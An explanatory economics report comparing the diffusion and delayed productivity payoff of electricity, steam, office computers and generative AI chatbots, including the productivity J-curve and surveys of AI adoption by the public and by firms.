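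Homes had to wait to be wired, but once they were, the family had the full benefit of electric light that evening. Many factories got motors early and did not see most of the gain until later. A chart of adoption would make factories look quicker than homes because it would not show this delay. As with the smartphone, productivity statistics would have missed most of the household benefit.

Electricity reached farm households more than 30 years after it reached towns, according to *The Anthropic Economic Index report* from the AI company Anthropic (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025). The educational programme IEEE REACH (2018) notes that just before the Second World War, nearly 80% of American homes used electric light, while more than 20% still relied on kerosene or gasoline.

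Power lines also changed the kinds of jobs people did. *Does Electricity Drive Structural Transformation?* compares American counties between 1910 and 1940. Power companies may have built lines where industry was already growing, so the analysis uses each county's potential for hydroelectric power to isolate the effect of the lines. The average expansion of high-voltage lines raised the share of machine operatives in a county's employment by 3.3 percentage points and lowered the share of farmers by 2.1 points. These changes are real but modest for a thirty-year period. The figures cover only jobs, so they do not show whether farms or factories became more productive.

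### How much of the 1920s gain came from electricity

In his 1990 paper, David found that industries that installed more electric motors on the factory floor also had faster growth in total factor productivity. Productivity growth rose by five percentage points between the 1910s and the 1920s, and the motors accounted statistically for about half of that increase. Other changes, such as continuous processing and more shift work, presumably account for much of the rest. The motors' share is uncertain, because an industry with booming sales would build new factories, buy motors and run its plants closer to capacity at the same time.

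David and Wright give a large share of the credit to the labour market. In the decade before 1914, more than a million immigrants a year had come to the United States, mostly from Europe. The war interrupted this flow, and legislation in the early 1920s ended it. After 1920, industrial workers' hourly wages relative to general prices were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about hiring, and workers changed jobs less often.

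The two imaginary factories show why the effects of wages and motors are hard to separate. If wages rise by 60%, a crate costs $136 to make in the old steam factory and $134 in the new electric one, so the owner who sensibly kept the steam plant now replaces it. Higher wages triggered the investment, but it was worth making only because the electric factory was available. Its cause therefore can't be split into a percentage for wages and a percentage for motors.

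There is decent evidence that expensive labour was not the only cause of the faster productivity growth. If employers had only replaced workers with more machinery, output per unit of capital should have fallen. It rose in all but two of seventeen industry groups, and industries that got more output from their capital tended to get more from their workers too. David and Wright also found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which points to a common cause. This is weaker evidence for electricity in particular, since wages also rose across industry. Henry Ford's assembly methods spread in the same decade, and they suited factories that carried power by wire.

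### Britain, steam and the question of a general law

Britain developed regional power networks later than the United States and built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933. By the end of the 1930s, British factories had roughly caught up with American ones in their use of electric power. David and Wright attribute this speed to a follower's ability to copy designs that others have already worked out.

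Electric motors spread faster in British factories than in American ones but brought smaller productivity gains. Growth in total factor productivity in British manufacturing rose from 0.6% a year before 1914 to 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, and output per unit of capital rose in every manufacturing group, but productivity growth stayed well below the American rate in the 1920s. David and Wright attribute part of the difference to American firms' experience with high wages, and part to the spread of high schools, whose graduates found it easier to learn new factory routines.

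Steam power was also slow to pay off. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, reports the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that steam's gains in Britain came only after 1830, some sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine. One reason is that a technology used in a small part of the economy adds little to national growth. If industries that use steam make up 5% of the economy and their productivity grows by 4% a year, they add only 0.2 percentage points. Kishtainy also points to reorganisation, since steam moved workers into factories. But Devine found that replacing a water wheel with a steam engine required far less factory redesign than electricity did, and that American manufacturers chose steam mainly for its cost and because it worked anywhere and in any season. Steam therefore supports the general claim that payoffs come late, but not the explanation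 that factories first had to be redesigned.

Steam and electricity both paid off late, but two cases are too few to establish a typical delay. Kishtainy notes that computers and communications technology raised productivity sooner than steam had. Steam and electricity also both succeeded, so they are a poor guide to technologies that looked equally promising in their twentieth year and never paid off. David and Wright, who compared electricity with computers, warned against using the comparison as a forecast. In their view, it shows that twenty disappointing years do not prove failure, but it cannot show whether or when a surge in productivity will follow.

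The reasons factory owners waited apply to other technologies better than the forty-year figure does, though they need not cause a similar delay. Steam plants wore out, which gave their owners occasions to rebuild. David (1990) points out that a firm's records and routines do not wear out in this way. A company that runs on information may never have to replace its old system, so its reorganisation could take longer than the factories' did.

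## Computers in offices

When Paul David compared computers with electricity in 1990, American companies had been buying them for more than thirty-five years, but economists could still find little sign that computers had raised productivity. The gains appeared in the national figures about five years later. Computing is the closest of the historical cases to AI, which does much of the same office work on the same machines. The evidence is also far better than for factory motors, because survey firms counted computers company by company.

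### From payroll machines to the internet

The US Census Bureau took delivery of UNIVAC I, one of the first computers sold commercially, in 1951, and by 1954 General Electric was using a UNIVAC I to run a factory payroll. For the next quarter-century, business computers were usually mainframes, large shared machines operated by specialists. Companies used them to process payrolls, bills and bank accounts in batches, and most office staff saw only the input forms and the printouts. The electronic spreadsheet (1979) and the IBM Personal Computer (1981) brought computing to individual desks. Firms then connected their desktop computers to each other and, from about 1995, to the web.

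Census Bureau household surveys found that the share of American workers who used a computer at work rose from about 25% in 1984 to 37% in 1989, 47% in 1993, 50% in 1997 and 56% in 2003. By 2003, about two in five workers used the internet or e-mail on the job. Falling prices drove much of this growth. Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2000), in a draft of *Computing Productivity*, report that the price of computers of a given quality fell by at least 20% a year for several decades. At that rate, a computer of the same quality costs a thousandth of the original price after 31 years.

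In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this the Solow paradox, and studies of the period supported his observation. *Beyond Computation* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2000) describes Stephen Roach's finding that computer investment per white-collar worker in services rose several hundred percent between 1977 and 1989, with no discernible rise in output per worker. Catherine Morrison and Ernst Berndt found that manufacturers' spending on high-tech capital, mostly computers, brought in less than it cost.

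Output per hour in American businesses grew by about 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973, and then by only about 1.5% a year until 1995. From 1995 to 2004 it grew by nearly 3% a year, which left it about 13% higher than if the 1973–1995 rate had continued.

The share of workers with a computer rose 22 percentage points between 1984 and 1993, when productivity grew slowly, but only about 9 points in the following ten years, which contain almost the whole productivity surge. Anyone predicting the gains from the number of users would have expected them a decade too early. As with the smartphone, the length of the delay depends on the starting date. Baily and colleagues count some fifty years from the computing advances of the late 1940s, but the surge began only 14 years after the IBM PC came out.

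### What companies had to change

MacroMed, a pseudonym for a large maker of medical products, bought computer-controlled machinery so that it could offer customers more variety. Management also abolished piece rates and let workers schedule the machines. The results were disappointing because workers, without meaning to resist, kept their old habits. One explained that the key to productivity was to avoid stopping the machine to change products. This had been good advice on the old equipment, but on the new machines it wasted the flexibility the company had paid for and filled the factory with half-finished goods. Management eventually moved the equipment to a new site with a handpicked young staff. Productivity there improved so much that managers had the windows painted black to keep competitors from looking in.

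Brynjolfsson and Hitt's *Beyond Computation* describes this case and that of Baxter, a hospital supplier. Baxter spent about $30 million on a system that let hospitals order electronically, mainly to save the $25 to $35 it cost to write out each order by hand. The system saved $10 to $15 million a year and cost about $3 million a year to run. Once Baxter could see what each hospital had in stock, it also began running the hospitals' stockrooms, and management thought the extra sales were worth more than the savings.

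Researchers picked these success stories because they were instructive. *Computing Productivity* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2003) is a broader test that follows 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. The 2000 draft, which covers about 600 firms, describes the method. A survey company had interviewed managers at about 25,000 sites and estimated the market value of each piece of hardware. Brynjolfsson and Hitt subtracted from each firm's output growth the part explained by its labour and other capital, then checked whether the remainder was larger at firms whose stock of computers had grown faster.

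Brynjolfsson and Hitt found that, over one-year periods, a firm with 10% more computer capital produced about 0.1% more. Computers made up about 1% of costs, so the extra output roughly paid for them. The gain was larger over longer periods. In one set of estimates in the draft, it rises steadily from 0.09% over one year to 0.44% over seven, and the seven-year figure means more than four dollars of output for each dollar of computer costs. In the published paper, the long-run effect is up to five times the short-run one. Brynjolfsson and Hitt think the gain grew because firms needed several years to reorganise around the machines.

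The design cannot rule out every other explanation. Part of the increase over longer periods could be statistical, because random errors in counting computers would hide more of the effect in one-year changes than in seven-year ones. Brynjolfsson and Hitt reran the main test with a method that corrects for such errors and for firms buying computers because business is good. This raised the short-run estimates but not the long-run ones, narrowing the gap. If well-run firms simply did better at everything, the estimated effect of research and development spending might have risen similarly over longer periods, but it did not.

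*Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2002) matched data on firms' computers with a survey of managers about who made decisions, how far the firm relied on teams, and how skilled the workers were. Its main estimates cover 250 firms, according to *Organizational Redesign Information Technologies and Workplace Productivity*. Firms with more computers also tended to have decentralised work and new products, and each of the three was worth more in firms that had the others. Firms with more computers also employed more skilled workers. AcaWiki's *Beyond the productivity paradox*, a summary of a 1998 article by Brynjolfsson and Hitt, reports that firms that combined computers with decentralised work were about 5% more productive than firms that did neither, while firms that bought computers and kept their old ways of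 working could end up worse off than if they had bought none. The survey recorded each firm's work practices at only one time, so it cannot show that changing them caused the gain.

In *Beyond Computation*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt estimate that the total capital associated with computers may be at least five times the amount statisticians record. On that estimate, each recorded dollar came with at least four unrecorded dollars of complementary investment, such as training and redesign.

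### The productivity J-curve

To see what this uncounted investment does to the statistics, start with growth accounting, the method Solow set out in the 1950s:

$$g_Y = s_K\,g_K + s_L\,g_L + g_A.$$

Here $g_Y$, $g_K$ and $g_L$ are the growth rates of output, capital and labour, and $s_K$ and $s_L$ are the shares of capital and labour in costs. The last term, $g_A$, is growth in total factor productivity. If output grows 3%, capital with a 35% share grows 4%, and labour with a 65% share grows 1%, then the inputs account for $1.4 + 0.65 = 2.05$ percentage points of output growth, and total factor productivity growth is the remaining 0.95 points. Nobody observes $g_A$ directly, so any error in measuring output or inputs ends up in it.

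Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, work out what happens when the mistake is uncounted investment. Their model has many kinds of capital, but a simplified version in dollars shows the argument. Let $r$ and $w$ be the yearly cost of using a unit of capital and of labour. The measured productivity gain in a year is the change in output that the change in inputs does not explain:

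$$M = \Delta Y - r\,\Delta K - w\,\Delta L.$$

Now suppose employees spend part of their time redesigning work and training each other, and call the value of that work $U$. It is output, because it creates something lasting, but nobody sells it, so $Y$ leaves it out. It adds to a stock of know-how, $H$, and each dollar of $H$ raises later output by $\rho$ dollars a year. The true gain has to include both:

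$$T = \Delta Y + \Delta U - r\,\Delta K - w\,\Delta L - \rho\,\Delta H.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

$$M = T - \Delta U + \rho\,\Delta H.$$

Measured productivity is too low while uncounted investment $U$ is growing, because the firm moves workers from producing measured output to producing that investment. It is too high later, when $U$ has stopped growing but the know-how $H$ is still raising output, because statisticians credit the extra output to productivity instead of the investment that produced it. Once $U$ and $H$ are both steady, the error in measured growth disappears, even if the firm keeps spending on $U$ every year.

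A hypothetical firm spends $10 million a year on staff and equipment and produces $10 million of goods. Both amounts stay constant. Over four years the firm puts $3 million of staff time into reorganising, and the resulting know-how earns 20% a year and does not depreciate. All figures except the last column are in millions of dollars.

| Year | Staff time spent reorganising | Know-how at start of year | Goods sold | Measured productivity growth |
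|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 9.5 | −5.0% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 9.1 | −4.2% |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 9.3 | +2.2% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 10.0 | +7.5% |
| 5 | 0 | 3.0 | 10.6 | +6.0% |
| 6 | 0 | 3.0 | 10.6 | 0% |

The true gain $T$ is zero in every row, so all the variation in the last column is measurement error. In year 2 the firm produces $10.1 million of goods and know-how combined, exactly what its inputs should yield, but the statistics show a second bad year. In years 4 and 5 it appears to become more efficient rapidly, but it is only earning a return on its earlier investment. It recovers the sales it gave up about midway through year 8. Any real productivity improvement would add to this pattern.

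Brynjolfsson and colleagues apply the idea to the whole American economy. They cannot observe the know-how, so they infer it from the stock market. If investors value a firm at far more than its countable assets, and the excess is larger at firms with more computers and software, the researchers count the excess as hidden capital. By this estimate, total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure. In the 2018 version of the paper, software accounts for more of the effect than hardware.

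The estimate assumes that investors are right and that high valuations reflect know-how rather than market power. A firm that can charge high prices because it has no serious competitor is also worth more than its assets. Even if correct, 15.9% is small compared with the slowdowns behind the paradox. Spread evenly over forty years, it adds about 0.4 percentage points a year to growth, while the slowdowns of 1973 and 2004 each reduced growth by more than a point.

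### Other explanations for the paradox

Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel gave a simpler answer to Solow in 1994, which is that there were too few computers to matter. If computers are 1% of costs, as in Brynjolfsson and Hitt's sample, and their quantity grows 25% a year, they add a quarter of a percentage point to annual output growth. Growth accounting attributes that to capital, so total factor productivity does not change. The sample leaves out most banks and insurers, which used more computers than other firms, but the true share was still small. The argument resembles the one about steam, which also began in a small part of the economy. It explains the years of slow productivity growth well, and it partly explains the surge, since firms' spending on computers jumped in the late 1990s.

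Some of the benefit may also have gone unrecorded because statisticians are poor at valuing variety and convenience. Brynjolfsson and Hitt describe a wholesaler whose total factor productivity grew by more than 9% a quarter after it computerised its inventory and reorganised its stock. It held far less of each product, but its total inventory barely changed because it stocked more products. A statistician looking only at total inventory would have missed the gain. But output has always been hard to measure, and such errors can only explain a slowdown if they got worse. The 2018 paper reports that Syverson found them too small to account for the more recent slowdown.

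The economist Robert Gordon accepted that productivity grew faster in the late 1990s but argued that most of the improvement came from companies that made computers, with little among those that used them. Researchers at the consultancy McKinsey found in 2001 that six sectors produced nearly all of the acceleration up to 1999. Two of them made computers and chips, but the six also included retailing and wholesaling, where the big gains came from chains such as Walmart that had rebuilt their distribution around computer data. Gordon's claim was therefore too strong, but he was right that most industries contributed little, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that computers were by then raising productivity across the economy.

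The boom also ended, both in the United States and elsewhere. Syverson (2022), in slides on *The Productivity J-Curve*, shows that growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 rich countries. In Australia, growth in output per hour fell from 2.2% a year to 1.2%. The slowdown is consistent with the J-curve, because measured growth should fall once firms have collected the return on earlier reorganisation. It is also consistent with the view that computers gave firms a large one-time improvement, after which there was little left to gain.

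### Using the J-curve to forecast

Disappointing early figures can be a sign of investment, as the J-curve describes, but a failed technology produces much the same figures at first. If the example firm's reorganisation had produced no useful know-how, its sales in years 1 to 5 would have been $9.5, $9.0, $9.0, $9.5 and $10.0 million. Its year 2 sales would have been about 1% lower than if the reorganisation had succeeded, a gap an outside observer would not notice. Its measured productivity would still have grown by more than 5% a year in years 4 and 5, as staff went back to their normal work. A rebound is therefore no evidence of success until productivity passes its starting level.

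The size and length of a dip are more informative. In the equation for $M$, growth in uncounted investment lowers productivity growth, so a high but steady level has no effect. To hide one point of growth a year, uncounted investment must rise by at least 1% of output every year. The slowdown took about 1.3 points a year off growth from 1973 to 1995, and uncounted investment would have had to rise by more than a quarter of national output to explain all of it. Brynjolfsson and Hitt's figures suggest a rise nearer 4%, since computers were about 1% of costs and each counted dollar came with perhaps four uncounted ones. Computing's J-curve can therefore explain only a small part of the slowdown, and a forecaster who uses a J-curve to account for decades of missing gains needs to find a very large rise in uncounted investment.

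Spending on reorganisation should be detectable even if it does not appear in national statistics. Firms that are reorganising hire consultants and software staff, run training courses and take experienced people off their usual work. If surveys of managers find many firms using a new tool but few changing anything else, the J-curve does not apply, and low productivity growth means only that the tool has had little effect so far. It could still do more later, but firms are not yet investing in those gains.

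The most useful evidence comes from the firms that started first. If a payoff is on its way, early adopters' productivity should pass its starting level while the national average is still flat, and their gains should grow over time. For computers, this evidence came late. A study of 60 business units in the early 1980s found no contribution from computers, so in 1987 Solow's readers could not tell from the data whether the payoff was delayed or would never come. Brynjolfsson and Hitt (1994), in *Computers and Economic Growth*, then found unusually high returns to computers at 367 large firms between 1988 and 1992. The paper's first draft is dated November 1993, about two years before the national productivity surge began.

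## Chatbots used by the public

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, which answer requests typed in ordinary language, have spread faster than personal computers or the internet did. They run on generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request. The *2025 Survey of Product Impact in the Connected Economy* (2025), from the technology trade association CCIA, ranks generative AI as the fastest-adopted general-purpose technology in history, ahead of the car, the internet and the smartphone. Good survey evidence supports its lead over computers and the internet, but its lead over the smartphone comes mostly from its first two years.

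### Measuring AI the way the Census Bureau measured PCs

In 1984 the Census Bureau began asking American workers whether they directly used a computer for their job. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, asked more than 10,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 almost the same question about generative AI in August and November 2024, and also asked about use outside work.

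The respondents came from an online panel of about 15 million people run by the survey company Qualtrics. Qualtrics chose whom to invite so that the sample resembled the population in age, sex, education and income, and the researchers weighted the answers to remove most of the remaining differences. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which uses later rounds of the survey, reports that panel members receive 30 to 50% of a $5.50 fee, or roughly two dollars. People who take online surveys for this payment may well be more comfortable with chatbots than other people are.

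The best check on Bick and colleagues' survey is a Pew survey that selected people by postal address and included those without internet access. In February 2024, 27% of Pew's respondents aged 18 to 64 had ever used ChatGPT, compared with 29% who reported using it in Bick and colleagues' survey later that year. The dates and questions differ, but a large bias would probably have produced a wider gap. Bick and colleagues' survey may also miss people who used generative AI without knowing the term, because the quarter of respondents who had never heard of it skipped the remaining questions and were counted as non-users.

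Bick and colleagues counted years from each technology's first mass-market product.

| Technology | First mass-market product | Share of people using it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | IBM PC, August 1981 | 20% after 3 years, 70% after 22 |
| Internet | opening to commercial traffic, April 1995 | 20% after 2 years, 60% after 7 |
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 40% after 2 years |

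They chose these dates partly by asking ChatGPT. Counting the PC's years from 1977, when the Apple II came out, would make generative AI's lead larger. At work, generative AI had hardly any lead, since 27% of workers used it after two years and 25% had used a computer after three. Outside work, the shares were 34% for generative AI and 5% for computers. The 2026 version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* raised the late-2024 figure for overall use from 40% to 45% and put generative AI ahead of the PC at work too.

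The team has repeated the survey every quarter. The share of working-age adults who use generative AI rose from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 51.9% in the second quarter of 2025 and 61.8% a year later (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*). Growth has been close to ten percentage points a year, with no sign of levelling off. In the latest quarter, 54.8% of working-age adults used it outside work, or nearly nine in ten users (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work*).

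Two widely quoted figures from Stanford University fit this series. Its AI Index for 2026 gives 53% adoption within three years, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's adoption monitor (2026) gives 62% for May 2026. The monitor draws on Bick and colleagues' survey, so its 62% is almost certainly the same number and adds no independent support. A separate survey, NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), found that 73% of Americans aged 18 to 29 used AI in their personal lives at least occasionally in November 2025, and that people over 60 used it least. Bick and colleagues' survey excludes people over 64, so its figure is probably too high for the whole adult population.

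Generative AI spread much faster than the smartphone at first, but only somewhat faster after that. A straight line between Pew's surveys puts smartphone ownership at 45% of American adults about five years after the iPhone went on sale. Generative AI had reached that level by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. Going from 45% to 62% then took the smartphone about 27 months and generative AI 21. The difference in this later period is probably even smaller, because the smartphone figures, unlike those for generative AI, include people over 64, who were slow to buy.

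### Why the start was so short

Most people already had what they needed to use ChatGPT. By 2022 about 97% of working-age Americans lived in a household with internet access. As Bick and colleagues point out, a PC buyer in the 1980s had to pay for expensive hardware, and an early internet user needed a modem and a subscription. ChatGPT was free to try, and anyone who could write a message could use it. That would explain why its lead over the PC was much larger at home, where no employer paid for the computer.

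Chatbots and smartphones are therefore not independent examples of fast diffusion. Chatbots spread quickly partly because smartphones already had, much as microwave ovens spread quickly into homes that already had wiring. Other apps are a closer match. CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* gives Facebook's time to a billion users as six years, and The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* gives it as eight and a half. ChatGPT was much faster by either figure. But according to Epoch AI, the products most likely to have reached 100 million people faster than ChatGPT are the mobile game Pokémon Go and the social network Threads, so reaching that many people quickly is a poor sign of economic importance.

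People can start using a chatbot without training because it accepts plain language, but they still have to find out what it is good for. Bick and colleagues' 2026 study found that experienced users apply generative AI to more of their tasks, and that factors that raise a person's use at work also predict more use outside it. They suggest that people make a one-time effort to learn the tool where the benefit is obvious, then use it for other things. If so, depth of use should follow breadth after some delay. Alternatively, people inclined to heavy use may simply have started earlier.

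### Trying a chatbot and relying on one

The number of users is a weaker measure of uptake for chatbots than for smartphones, because opening a free chatbot once takes no commitment, while a smartphone buyer has spent several hundred dollars and will carry the phone for years. The largest user numbers for chatbots come from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

| Date | ChatGPT users | Paying users | Share paying |
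|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 110 million | 6 million | 5% |
| April 2025 | 500 million | 20 million | 4% |
| February 2026 | 900 million | 50 million | 6% |
| December 2026 | 1.2 billion | 100 million | 8% |

Epoch AI took the first two rows from press reports. The other two are OpenAI's statements. OpenAI made the last one to reporters, and DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) relays it from Bloomberg. The February count of paying users covers only individual subscribers, while the December count may include people whose employers pay, so some of the apparent rise from 6% to 8% could come from counting different groups.

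The 1.2 billion figure, equal to roughly one in seven people in the world, overstates how many people use ChatGPT every week. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) points to a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI researchers, who counted signed-in users by account and everyone else by browser cookie. This method counts a person twice if they have two accounts, or if they visit from a phone and a laptop without signing in. OpenAI has not made clear when it began including visitors who do not sign in, which makes the trend harder to read. The announced figure rose by only 100 million between late February and the end of July 2026, then by another 200 million by the end of September. The second increase may be real growth, a change in counting or some of each. Even with this generous count, OpenAI reached its first billion seven months later than it had planned,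 according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026).

Frequency of use is more informative. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that nearly 90% of American users use generative AI every week but only a quarter use it every day, which makes daily users about 15% of working-age adults. In Bick and colleagues' original 2024 results, 82% of users had used it in the previous week and 23% had used it every day that week. The number of users has grown a great deal since then, but the typical user uses it only slightly more regularly. By contrast, few smartphone owners go a whole day without using their phone.

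OpenAI's own records are more encouraging. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) follows a sample of accounts opened from October 2025 onwards and finds that, six months after signing up, users send 50% more messages a day than at first and have tried twice as many kinds of task. The second result is weaker evidence because it counts every kind of task a person has ever tried, so it cannot fall. Both six-month figures also come only from people who signed up in the first few weeks of the sample, since the data end in May 2026. Still, the increase in messages is evidence that some new users come to rely on ChatGPT more. The survey's question about days of use would miss such a change in a person who goes from two messages a day to ten.

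Most of this private use will never appear in productivity figures, for the same reason that watching video on a phone does not. Use at work might, and Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) estimate in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* that it saves 2.2% of all hours worked.

### What each answer costs

A phone maker earns its money when it sells the phone, and heavy use afterward costs it almost nothing. An AI company has to run its computers for every answer. If each answer costs it a tenth of a cent, a person who asks one question a week costs about five cents a year, and a person who asks thirty a day costs about $11. OpenAI pays for free use partly with advertising, which was bringing in $1 billion a year by the end of August 2026, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*. With more than a billion weekly users, that is at most a dollar each per year. At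 the assumed cost per answer, advertising would cover the casual user's cost many times over but less than a tenth of the heavy user's.

AI companies therefore limit depth of use. Epoch AI notes that free users mostly get weaker models, or get the best ones with strict limits on requests. Counting free users as AI adopters hides a diffusion lag, because many of them have never used the systems that make the news.

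The total computing power available also limits chatbot use. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve economists, describes how AI companies divide their data centres between research, training new models and answering users' requests, so chips used for research or training are not available to the public. Investment in data centres has climbed sharply, but demand for some inputs has been growing faster than production. Memory chips have become more expensive, and Carollo and colleagues judge that the price rises were large enough to raise overall inflation. Early electricity users faced a similar limit while utilities built power stations, but early smartphone buyers mostly did not.

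Falling costs work in the other direction. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall and much faster than the average. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year, so algorithms probably account for only part of the trend. The price of electricity fell by 10% a year at its fastest, between 1912 and 1920. If costs fell 13-fold a year, the $11 user would cost 84 cents after one year.

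But that holds only if the user is content with last year's quality, and most paying users are not. Epoch AI found that developers who buy Anthropic's models through the marketplace OpenRouter move almost entirely to the newest one within two months. They also use more. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported that the company's volume of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) grew 50-fold between November 2023 and October 2024, while the number of ChatGPT users grew about threefold. If a company had to serve 50 times as many tokens at one-thirteenth of the cost per token, its computing bill would still almost quadruple. Cheaper AI therefore makes wide, light use affordable fairly reliably, but its effect on heavy use of the best models is much harder to predict.

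Chatbots also improve differently from phones. The company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, without users having to buy or install anything. Even free iPhone software updates spread more slowly. By Epoch AI's count, they take about five weeks to reach half of eligible phones and five months to reach 70%. A person who told Bick and colleagues that they used generative AI in both 2024 and 2026 was using a far more capable product the second time, but that improvement does not show up in the adoption curve.

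### Advice and company without a gatekeeper

People at home can ask a chatbot for medical advice, or use one for company at night, without any institution's approval, whereas a hospital that wants a chatbot to advise patients has to satisfy its lawyers, its doctors and probably a regulator. Any harm or benefit from public use therefore arrives about as fast as adoption does. For this kind of safety-relevant deployment, the comparison with consumer technologies such as smartphones predicts the timing well.

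The largest recent survey of such use is a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, which 404 Media reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). In the survey, 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship.

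The link with loneliness does not establish that companions make people lonely, because lonely people have more reason to look for company and a survey taken at one time cannot separate the two explanations. To do that, researchers would have to follow the same people for a year or two, or give some of them access to a companion at random. The finding that 93% have a close friend in person is reassuring about young people in general but less so about companion users. If all of the remaining 7% were among the third who had used a companion, about one companion user in five would have no close friend in person. The real proportion is probably lower, but the overall figure does not rule this out.

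Records of conversations make this look much less common. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes a 2025 study in which the company's economists and David Deming analysed 1.5 million conversations. The United Nations University's summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, reports that 49% of messages asked for advice or information and that conversations about relationships were rare. This is compatible with Gallup's 33%, because Gallup counted people and the study counted messages. Someone who talks to a chatbot about a break-up for one evening and asks it about homework for the rest of the year is included in Gallup's 33%, but almost all of their messages are about homework. Even a small share of messages is a large number, since 1% of 2.5 billion a day would be 25 million.

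This evidence covers the youngest users least. Bick and colleagues survey nobody under 18, and OpenAI leaves minors out of its analysis of how use has expanded. Gallup's sample is useful partly because it starts at 15, but it measures whether people have ever used a companion, which counts someone who tried one once the same as a regular user.

Scale also means that a rare failure can affect many people. Suppose a chatbot gives seriously harmful advice to one weekly user in 100,000. Among 1.2 billion users, that is 12,000 people a week, yet a trial with a few thousand volunteers would most likely have found no cases. The company can correct the fault for everyone with a single update, which the maker of a faulty appliance could not do. But an update can also introduce a new fault, which the public will be the first to encounter.

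## AI in ordinary firms

Estimates of the share of firms that used AI in 2026 range from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten, mainly because researchers asked different people different questions.

Estimates of the share of firms using AI range from about 25% of American businesses, as reported to the US Census Bureau in early October 2026, to 88% in McKinsey's survey of mostly large corporations. In Britain, the government surveyed 3,503 businesses by telephone for *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026). It found that 32% used AI, double the share a year before (Ingham, *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*, 2026). *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at 69%, based on a survey of senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain,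 Germany and Australia. Among customers of Ramp, which provides corporate payment cards, 55.9% paid for AI in September 2026. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2026) explains how Ramp's index works.

| Source | Who is counted | What counts as use | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, October 2026 | American businesses with employees, of every size | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | about 25% |
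| British government, January to April 2026 | British businesses, by telephone | at least one AI technology | 32% |
| Ramp, September 2026 | American businesses that use Ramp | a payment to an AI company | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, November 2025 to January 2026 | firms in four countries, through a senior executive | the executive reports that the firm uses AI | 69% |
| McKinsey, late 2025 | mostly large corporations | AI in at least one business function | 88% |

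### Why the figures differ

The Census Bureau surveys 200,000 businesses from a panel of 1.2 million every two weeks, so each business answers once every twelve weeks. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) traces how the wording of the survey's AI question has changed. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in "producing goods or services" during the last two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. A plumber who used a chatbot to write invoices could correctly have answered no. The Bureau then began asking about AI in "any of its business functions", which includes writing invoices.

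The change in the Census question greatly affects measured adoption. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) cites a comparison in which 7% of American firms used AI to produce goods or services and 17% used it in any function. A chart that joined the two Census series would show adoption jumping in the winter of 2025–26, but much of that jump would come from the new question. Under the new wording, the share rose from 17% in March 2026 to about 25% in October, which is a real increase in adoption.

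The old series was also misleading. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the Census data in which AI use among the largest firms seemed to be falling, from about 14% to 12%. Under the new wording, the share of firms with 250 or more staff using AI rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. The series may break again, because an executive order made the Bureau replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI" from 19 October 2026, though the question explains that SI was formerly called AI.

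Most firms are small, and the Census counts a café the same as a supermarket chain. In October, between 21% and 24% of firms used AI in every size group up to 49 staff, and the share rose only above that size. Suppose an economy has 980 firms with 5 staff each and 20 firms with 500, and that 23% of the small firms and 41% of the large ones use AI. Then 23% of firms use AI, but those firms employ 35% of the workers. Surveys aimed at large companies will therefore produce much higher figures than the Census, even if every firm answers accurately.

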